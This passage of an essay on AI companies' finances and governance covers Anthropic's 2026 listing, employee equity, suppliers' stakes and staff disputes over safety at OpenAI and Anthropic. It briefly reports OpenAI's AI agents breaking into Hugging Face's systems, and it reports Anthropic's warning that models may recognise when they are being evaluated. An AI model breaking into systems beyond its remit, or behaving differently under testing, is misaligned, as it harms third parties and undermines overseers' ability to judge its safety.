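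Anthropic's accounts record part of this gain as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), cites a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments, because the company owed their holders more as its shares rose in value. Most of the loss was therefore a transfer to lenders such as Amazon and Google from the other owners, whose stake shrinks when the notes convert.

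### What Anthropic's workers hold

Most reports of the listing valued the equity of Anthropic's 5,300 staff at about $232 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) traces the figure to the company's filing. At the end of September, workers held 1.77 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. The company had promised another 1.03 billion shares as restricted stock units, which workers receive after meeting conditions such as staying for a set time. Together these cover 2.8 billion shares, an average of about 528,000 per employee, worth $43.9 million at $83 a share.

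Few employees hold close to the mean amount. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five joined later. Their options cost more, and the company had fewer years to award them. Options granted through 2023 cost an average of 52 cents a share, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The filing does not show how the awards are divided. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports estimates from a model by Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 600 employees have more than $100 million, as many as 2,800 have more than $10 million and about 5,100 have more than $1 million. If that is right, the median employee holds little more than $10 million, about a quarter of the mean.

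Another research firm, Sacra, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held $1 million or more. Sacra counted only vested equity, which workers had already earned, and assumed a lower company value. Excluding unvested equity matters because about $85 billion of the $232 billion consists of stock units that workers had not yet earned on the day of the listing, and some of the options had not vested either.

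The mean has other, smaller errors. It ignores the cost of exercising the options, which would lower it by about $1 million, and it may include options held by former employees, who are not among the 5,300. It also leaves out shares that workers obtained earlier and still own, which would raise it. The share price affects the mean more than any of these errors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) calculated $59.1 million per employee from the opening price of $111.50. The same calculation a day later gave $46.6 million.

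The $232 billion pool excludes the founders' own shares. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts each founder's holding at 230 to 240 million shares, worth $19 to $20 billion at the listing price. The pool probably does include a few awards to founders. In 2025 Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 1.7 million stock units and 1 million options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Even if they kept them all, each person's awards would be worth about $225 million, or a thousandth of the pool. Adding the seven founders' own shares would raise the mean from $44 million to about $70 million.

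The stake rule depends on how much the value of a worker's holdings changes with the company's fortunes. A $10 change in the share price moves the average holding by $5.3 million and a $10 million holding by $1.2 million. A worker in the middle of Hill's ranking would lose most of $10 million if Anthropic fell far behind, which is close to the stake in the earlier invented example. Such a worker gains from haste unless they put a very high value on avoiding a disaster.

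But people who have already made a fortune may care less about making another. Someone with $50 million might pass up another $50 million for a safer world more readily than someone with no savings would pass up their first million. The stake rule treats every dollar alike, so it probably overstates the richest workers' financial motive to win.

### Selling, donating and leaving

Workers can reduce their stake by selling shares. After most listings, a lock-up prevents this for three to six months. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell another 35 percent after it publishes its annual results, early in 2027. Someone with $10 million of shares who sells as much as possible both times would still have $5.5 million in Anthropic. If they put the rest into an index fund, they would also own a little of Google, Amazon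 and Nvidia.

After those two occasions, most staff may sell only under a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many workers. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior managers. The plans stop people from trading on inside information, but a worker who discovers a danger in a new model also cannot sell before the public learns of it, and their shares lose value if the news lowers the price. So the new rules leave in place the problem that prompted the proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash.

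According to Financial Express, the founders must wait longer to sell, generally about a year, although they may transfer up to 29 percent of their holdings after about six months.

MarketWatch calculates that insiders could have sold up to 315 million shares on the first day, when 857 million changed hands, but nobody outside the company knows how many they did sell. In April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares back at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Seven months later those shares were worth $14.9 billion at the listing price, about $10 billion more than the sellers received. Workers who saw this have a reason to keep their shares, even if a financial adviser would tell them to spread their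 risk.

Donating shares reduces a worker's personal stake but may increase their interest in the share price. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge a quarter, and Anthropic adds one share for each. If an early employee with $10 million of vested shares pledges half, they keep $5 million and the charity receives $20 million of shares. A 10 percent rise in the share price would then be worth $500,000 to the employee and $2 million to the charity. A donor who values the charity's money as much as their own would have a stake in the share price 2.5 times as large as before the pledge.

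The other shareholders pay for the matching shares, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shares represent. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a large non-cash expense for these gifts in figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit of $2.46 billion before stock pay and charitable gifts of shares, according to Gulf News (2026). The $3 billion difference went mostly to workers and charities, so the interests of shareholders and workers also diverge within one company.

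Workers who leave give up their unvested shares, but some may now be rich enough not to mind. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of many departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees*. It is too early to know whether they will happen. Someone who moved to OpenAI would keep their vested Anthropic shares and receive OpenAI shares as well. If the two holdings were of similar size, that person would be indifferent to which company did better.

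The workers' wealth also affects people with no connection to the company. The property firm Redfin estimated that current and former Anthropic employees could together afford 9 percent of all the homes in San Francisco, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The typical home there sold for $1.7 million in October, nearly 19 percent more than a year earlier. Much of that rise came before any worker could sell shares on the stock market, and other AI companies pay well too, so Anthropic's listing explains at most some of it. First-time buyers in the city still face higher prices partly because of the companies' success, an effect that Korinek and Balwit count as an externality.

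### OpenAI's workers

OpenAI's workers also own shares, but these have no stock market price. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. By late March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). That figure is probably out of date, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at its listing.

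OpenAI has also prepared to list. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), it considered filing in the second half of 2026 and raising at least $60 billion. In June 2026 Axios expected that investors could compare the two companies' prospectuses by the time Anthropic set its price, but Anthropic reached the market first. The private sales show that OpenAI's workers have gained in the same way, but not how much each has gained. To calculate their mean holding, an outsider would need the number of options and stock units outstanding, which a company normally publishes when it lists.

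### What Anthropic told its shareholders about safety and speed

Anthropic warned investors that its board might not settle conflicts between shareholders, the public purpose and other affected people in the shareholders' favour, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure* (2026). A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that the directors of a public benefit corporation need not get the highest reasonable price when the company is for sale. The ruling weakens one cause of amoral drift, the takeover bid that directors feel obliged to accept. Twitter's directors, by contrast, could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer merely because they thought him a bad owner, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

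The same freedom lets directors favour profit. The law requires a public benefit corporation to report on its mission at least every two years but does not require an independent audit. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, a more definite commitment than its mission because shares can be counted.

Anthropic promised less about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to admit outside evaluators but not to pace development alone, because it believes the rest must happen across the industry. He also finds that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he wrote that Anthropic would pace its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are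 safe".

The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would hold back a model it thought unsafe, and the prospectus refers to not going slower than rivals with models Anthropic thought safe enough. But the risk in a race comes largely from models that companies think are safe enough, because releasing one can still lead every company to release its next model sooner, as in Gan's contest.

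The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* highlights another argument in the prospectus, that Anthropic must build more powerful models to make AI safer. The argument has some merit, since researchers need an advanced system to study dangers that appear only in advanced systems. But it justifies keeping up with rivals better than it justifies getting ahead of them, and it would apply equally to every company in the race.

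The disclosures about testing make it harder to tell whether a model is "safe enough". Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company also said that unexpected abilities may go unnoticed until after release. Its models now contribute to its research, so progress might outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new ones, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

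The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, although it described the work as resource-intensive and its returns as unclear. Anthropic has said that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. In Gan's baseline, companies devote 5 percent of all their computing power to safety. Anthropic's 6 percent covers only research, so safety's share of its total computing power is lower. However, one week is a small sample, and some safety work needs little computing power.

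Anthropic's long-term contracts add financial pressure to keep growing. As NDTV Profit explains, its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it unable to meet its obligations. Its cloud agreements total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 to $64 billion a year if spread evenly. Mowshowitz's broader count of computing commitments comes to roughly $800 billion.

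Anthropic, however, had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised about $117 billion in November. That would cover the cloud payments for roughly four to five and a half years even with no revenue, so the company could afford to delay a model for some months. It is the shareholders who bought in at a $1.5 trillion valuation who need rapid growth, because that price makes sense for a company with less than $20 billion in quarterly revenue only if the growth continues.

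### Suppliers on both sides

Four of the largest suppliers of chips and computing power own part of Anthropic, and three of them have also invested in OpenAI.

| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | Investment in OpenAI | Anthropic's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of shares, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026 | At least $110 billion |
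| Google | 13.7% of shares | No reported stake | At least $114.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025, and part of the private sale | About 27% of shares in October 2025 | $31 billion |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025, and $10 billion in the private sale | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | Its chips, largely through cloud companies |

The percentages for Amazon and Google come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The other buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. OpenAI has also made large purchase commitments, including one in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

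In a typical deal, suppliers invest in an AI company that buys their products. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, including at most $5 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, whose data centres use Nvidia's chips. At a hypothetical profit margin of 30 percent, Microsoft would earn $9 billion from those sales, even if its Anthropic shares never rose in value. It would gain more if the shares rose. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose both the value of its shares and the remaining sales, and would need other customers for its data centres.

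A supplier with shares in a customer has more reason than an ordinary supplier to help that customer survive and grow, but it may also own shares in the customer's competitors. Suppose that $100 of future profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. Amazon's shares entitle it to $14.70 of the gain. If it invested the full $50 billion in OpenAI at the March valuation, it owns about 6 percent of that company and bears $5.90 of the loss, so it comes out nearly $9 ahead. Microsoft loses about $27 on OpenAI and gains less than $2 on Anthropic. Nvidia owns between 3 and 4 percent of each company if it invested the full amounts, so it roughly breaks even. These figures are approximate because later share issues have reduced the older stakes, but the differences between the suppliers are large.

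Nvidia is therefore close to being a diversified shareholder, but the stake rule does not predict that it would want the race to slow. It sells chips to both companies and to the firms that rent computing power to them, so it gains from their total spending. Anthropic alone has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

Google is a part-owner, supplier and rival of Anthropic. If $100 of profit moves from Gemini to Claude, Google loses $100 and recovers $13.70 through its shares, plus whatever it earns by renting Anthropic more computing power. It would rather lose a customer to Anthropic than to OpenAI, but it would much rather keep the customer. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power. SpaceXAI also rents computing power to Anthropic while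 selling a competing model, Grok, but it owns no Anthropic shares.

Some financial investors also back rival AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists $3 billion from Sequoia Capital and $2 billion from Dragoneer among the reported investments in Anthropic, and both firms also own shares in OpenAI. OpenAI asked its investors in 2024 to avoid rival start-ups, but this evidently did not keep the two groups of owners separate for long.

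Korinek and Balwit's division into two opposed groups therefore fits workers and founders much better than owners and suppliers. Most workers have nearly all their wealth in one company. A stake in a single AI company is a minor asset for the largest suppliers. Amazon's 14.7 percent stake in Anthropic was worth about 5 percent of Amazon's market value before the listing, and Google's stake was worth about 4 percent of its parent company's. An Amazon shareholder or warehouse worker would hardly notice if OpenAI overtook Anthropic, but might notice if the whole industry's spending collapsed.

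### Share prices around the listing

Shares in Anthropic, the industry's suppliers and the owner of a rival fell together around the listing. If one company's gain were simply its rival's loss, good news for Anthropic should lower its competitors' shares and raise its suppliers'. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.02 percent on 19 November, its sixth daily fall in a row. Before trading opened the next morning, Anthropic was down by as much as 10 percent. Nvidia and AMD, which supply the industry, had fallen at least 2 percent, while Micron and SpaceX, which owns the rival Grok, were down more than 5 percent. SK Hynix and Samsung, which make memory chips, each lost over 7 percent in Seoul.

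Gulf News reports several explanations from analysts. Chris Beauchamp of the trading firm IG thought that brokers were selling other technology shares to pay for Anthropic's, and that insiders would soon sell too. Kristina Hooper of Man Group thought that investors had hoped the listing would revive enthusiasm for data centres and were disappointed. Nvidia's latest results had also failed to reassure the market. Beauchamp's explanation implies that Anthropic's listing drew money from its rivals, while Hooper's implies that all AI companies rise and fall together. A few days of prices are not enough to show which explanation, if either, is right.

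Investors had also known about the listing since Anthropic filed for it confidentially in June, so by November other companies' share prices should already have reflected most of what it meant for them. Only surprises, such as the final price and the strength of demand, could still move those share prices. Anthropic's own shares had no trading history, so there was no normal pattern of movement to compare a fall with.

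Economists use event studies to deal with such problems. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then compare its return after an announcement with the return predicted from the market's movement. A share that normally moves one and a half times as much as the market should have fallen about 3 percent on 19 November. If it fell 4 percent, the abnormal return is minus 1 percent. But if its daily returns typically differ from the prediction by 2.5 percentage points for no visible reason, that 1 percent can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. A researcher would need about 100 similar announcements to detect an average effect of half a percent.

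Caproasia claims that Anthropic's announcement of a new automation tool in February 2026 caused a $285 billion fall in the shares of software, financial services and asset management companies, but it does not adjust for the market's movement or for other news. If the announcement caused some of the fall, the companies that lost business to Anthropic, or expected to, were mostly outside the AI race. Their workers and shareholders would be in neither of Korinek and Balwit's two groups.

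The economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang used a more careful method to study the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which largely surprised investors. They ranked American listed companies by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could affect. After the release, shares in the most exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. Investors evidently expected many users of the technology to gain from it, which supports the view that the total gains from AI aren't fixed. But the study covers only one event, and it examines companies that use AI, not those competing to build it.

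A direct test of business stealing between Anthropic and OpenAI would need daily share prices for both. Until OpenAI lists, researchers can use only the share prices of its partial owners, such as Microsoft, and those prices depend so much on the companies' other businesses that any effect of OpenAI's performance is hard to detect.

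## What staff and investors did in disputes over safety

Disputes inside AI companies are better evidence of what staff and investors would give up for safety than holdings and share prices, which show only how much they stand to gain. Both groups had to take sides, sometimes at their own expense. The largest dispute was at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and had to accept his return within five days.

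### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Four of its six directors made the decision: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and built new products on its models, learned of the dismissal only about a minute before the public did, according to Neuron Makers, an unsigned online history. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as chairman of the board and resigned the same day.

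Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, so they could only try to persuade it. Several, including Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's staff. According to press reports, the deal valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.

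On Sunday night the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. On Monday OpenAI's staff published an open letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and all the directors resigned. The signers complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay on.

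Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign credible. People who resign usually have to find new jobs one by one, but Microsoft told OpenAI's staff that it had positions for all of them, and its chief technology officer promised to match their pay. They could have stayed together and kept using Microsoft's servers. The board had legal control of OpenAI throughout, but it risked being left without employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes Altman's return to this combination of a "powerful investor-supplier" and an "irreplaceable labor force".

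### Shares, loyalty and distrust

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. An employee with $2 million of vested shares could have expected to sell some of them within weeks, but would have been left with very little if everyone else had moved to Microsoft.

But the sale cannot have been everybody's motive. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, so about half of its staff in November had joined within the year and probably had few or no vested shares to sell. Most of them must have signed too, since more than 90 percent of all employees did. Their unvested shares would also have lost their value if the company collapsed, so money may still have mattered to them.

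In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said that staff had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. She said that some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. She also said that people were afraid to oppose Altman.

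The board's silence gave staff another reason to sign. The directors never told them that safety was at stake, and Shear said publicly that the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, found in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that investigation. Toner's account differs in that she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even if she is right, staff did not know this when they signed.

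Court records from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that people who signed the staff letter did not necessarily trust Altman. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Yet Murati's name was at the top of the letter, and Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Both apparently wanted to save the company more than they wanted to remove him.

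Sutskever also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed the merger. He said he had not expected the staff to cheer the dismissal, but had not expected them to feel strongly about it either.

Most OpenAI staff seem to have been trying to keep their company alive, partly because they held shares in it. They did not knowingly choose money over safety, because nobody had presented the choice to them that way. But their victory affected safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence "sort of sealed the deal", and that people who worked mainly on such questions had since become marginal. He acknowledged that he had not seen what happened behind the scenes. Jan Leike, who led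 much of OpenAI's safety research, had called on the board to resign in November 2023. Six months later he left, complaining that safety had taken second place to new products, and joined Anthropic.

### The cost of speaking out in 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing their vested shares unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the terms that month. Altman apologised and said he had not known about them. OpenAI then said it would not take back vested shares and released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it.

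Kokotajlo had left in April and refused to sign. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, notes that he spoke out although OpenAI had initially made his equity conditional on signing. He valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept it in the end, but he could not have known that he would when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence that he believed his warnings.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, known as the "right to warn" letter. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The Hill also lists Anthropic, because one of the two from DeepMind had worked there earlier. The signers argued that while government oversight was ineffective, insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, and that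 confidentiality agreements kept them from doing so. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism.

Six of the letter's thirteen signers were anonymous, including all those who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently expected to suffer for using their names. Platformer objected that the group called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Confidentiality agreements partly explain the lack of detail, because OpenAI had released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it, but not from their duty to protect its secrets. Still, outsiders could check little in the letter.

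Staff who raised concerns inside the company also ran risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says a memo he sent the board about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal, and no outsider has settled who is right.

Speaking out has become less risky since then. Anthropic said in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company, and that it would not enforce them. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, but it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, and it does not protect those who take a warning to the public. The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal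 reports. People who resign still lose their unvested shares, which can be worth more than everything they have earned so far.

### The campaign against Greg Brockman's donations

Brockman returned to OpenAI with Altman in 2023 and remained its president. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future also announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. That year, some of the staff criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman said that he had made it in a personal capacity.

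The group's methods also embarrassed the company. Agencies working for Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a video about the threat of Chinese AI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Build American AI also admitted that one of its contractors had run several anonymous accounts on X.

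At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the super PAC, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff an advance copy of a blog post declaring that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI (Lovely 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about what a distraction the super PAC had become and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July some staff together pledged over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The public learned of Brockman's reversal only on 30 September, from *The New York Times*.

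Accounts of OpenAI's ties to the super PAC still conflict. Lehane advised on its creation, and the director of Build American AI told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of its four funders. The super PAC denies that it ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI says that neither it nor the Brockmans have donated to Build American AI.

Staff pressure may have affected the money less than Lovely's title suggests. The super PAC had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so the payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane, and Brockman did not rule out paying later. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the employees' $200,000 was less than a hundredth of what Brockman had withheld.

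Staff may have had a larger effect on OpenAI's own policy. They had also objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which Build American AI also endorsed after it passed. The timing suggests that the staff's objections mattered, though OpenAI had other reasons to change its position, including bad publicity.

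The staff warned managers that the donations would drive talented people to Anthropic, which has a stricter reputation on safety, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. Staff had used the same power in 2023, when they threatened to leave for Microsoft. The warning gave OpenAI's leaders a commercial reason to take a position that cautious employees preferred. Competition for staff can therefore slow a race as well as speed it up, if enough of the people companies want to hire care about safety and can find a rival that seems more careful.

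### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control AI systems. They said each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

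The signers' only request was that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) pointed out on the day, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that they were not yet asking anybody to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording for winning so many signatures. People could sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come, without endorsing a particular view of how AI might kill people or using the word "pause", which recalled earlier and more divisive campaigns.

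The list had grown to 1,224 names by the day after publication, when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and to more than 1,290 by about 30 July, when Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted Sutskever among the signers. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gave the number as 1,324 by early August. Six in seven of those people had signed by the first day, so the organisers must have found most of their support before they published.

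The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on 28 July has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes slightly later counts by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared them with the number of people listing each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

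| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are approximate. Trask searched the web page for each company's name, so he may also have counted job titles beside people's comments. His staff total for Google seems to include only DeepMind, its AI laboratory, although some signers work elsewhere in Google, so Google's true share is lower. Correcting both problems would not change the order of the companies. Mowshowitz adds that prominent people were much more likely than average to sign, and that SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent.

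OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Staff at the two companies who signed were therefore supporting their employer's official position.

### Coxon's resignation and the staff groups

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, signed the letter in July and resigned on 8 September. Obsolete quotes his post warning that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post had more than 100 million views within a day. He told a reporter that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more afraid that models were developing faster than companies could control them.

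NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. Hill estimated that nearly all of Anthropic's employees held more than $1 million at the listing. If that is roughly right, even a recent hire probably gave up a large sum. His departure is the clearest evidence in these disputes since Kokotajlo's refusal that a person put their concern above their shares.

A *New York Times* report, reprinted in The Irish Times, describes how colleagues reacted to Coxon's posts. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying, and another was glad that he had. Workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Three researchers added public warnings. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that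 AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone.

Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its founders want stronger safeguards and want to help workers act together to hold their companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin urged people considering resigning to also ask how they could use their leverage by staying.

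One researcher's resignation hardly slows a company, as the argument about small shareholders in a takeover suggests, and it leaves the company with one fewer cautious employee. Coxon's resignation mattered because it attracted attention, which the next person to resign may not get. Hundreds of employees acting together have power, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, but those staff had one simple demand, a deadline and an employer ready to hire them all. Members of a coalition that wanted a slower pace would need to agree on how slow is slow enough, and their shares would probably lose value if they succeeded.

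### What it cost to take part

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would slow every company. The race models predict that even a self-interested worker could support this. In the earlier example, a worker with a $10 million stake in company A expects to lose $100,000 if both companies speed up, nothing if both hold back, and $550,000 if only A holds back. A selfish worker at A would therefore sign a letter asking both companies to slow down, but not one asking only A.

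Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signers, gave the same reasoning without mentioning money. He wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The calculation assumes that a joint slowdown would not change the value of the prize. If it cut the value of $10 million of shares by more than 1 percent, this worker would lose more than $100,000 and be better off with the race. A slowdown could easily do that, since investors have paid prices that assume years of rapid growth. Signing would then be against the worker's financial interest, but only slightly, because the signers asked for tools, not a slowdown, and one more name among more than a thousand barely changes the outcome.

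Signing the letter together also avoided a legal risk that the companies would face if they agreed with each other to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such a deal between rivals could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. US competition law generally allows rivals to petition the government together, and the letter was such a petition.

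A hostile reading is that the signers stood to gain. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan newsletter article, accuses Amodei and his allies of wanting a cartel, in which the leading companies slow down together behind rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. A rule that locked in the companies' current ranking would favour workers at the leaders. The high share of signers at Anthropic and the absence of SpaceXAI fit this reading, but they also fit the simpler explanation that Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI. The cartel reading cannot explain why Coxon called for a slowdown after giving up his shares.

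The disputes differ most in what the participants put at risk:

| Episode | Who took part | What they wanted | What they risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | A new board and their chief executive back | Little, once Microsoft had offered them jobs |
| "Right to warn", 2024 | 13 current and former staff | Freedom to criticise their companies | Future jobs, and in Kokotajlo's case his vested shares |
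| Brockman's donations, 2026 | An unknown number of OpenAI staff | No link between OpenAI and the super PAC | Their standing with senior managers |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,324 people by early August | Tools that could slow every company | Little, where their employer agreed |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | One person | Slower development | A job and his unvested shares |

Across these cases, many people acted when they had little to lose, but few did when they had a lot to lose. The stake rule predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that most staff would always put their shares first. Nobody has yet asked a whole company's staff to accept a real loss for safety. The closest case is OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 while it continues its safety work. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions this decision among the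 pressures on the two companies. The delay leaves OpenAI's workers without a public market for their shares, but executives made the decision, and workers can still hope for a later listing at a higher price.

### Who the letters leave out

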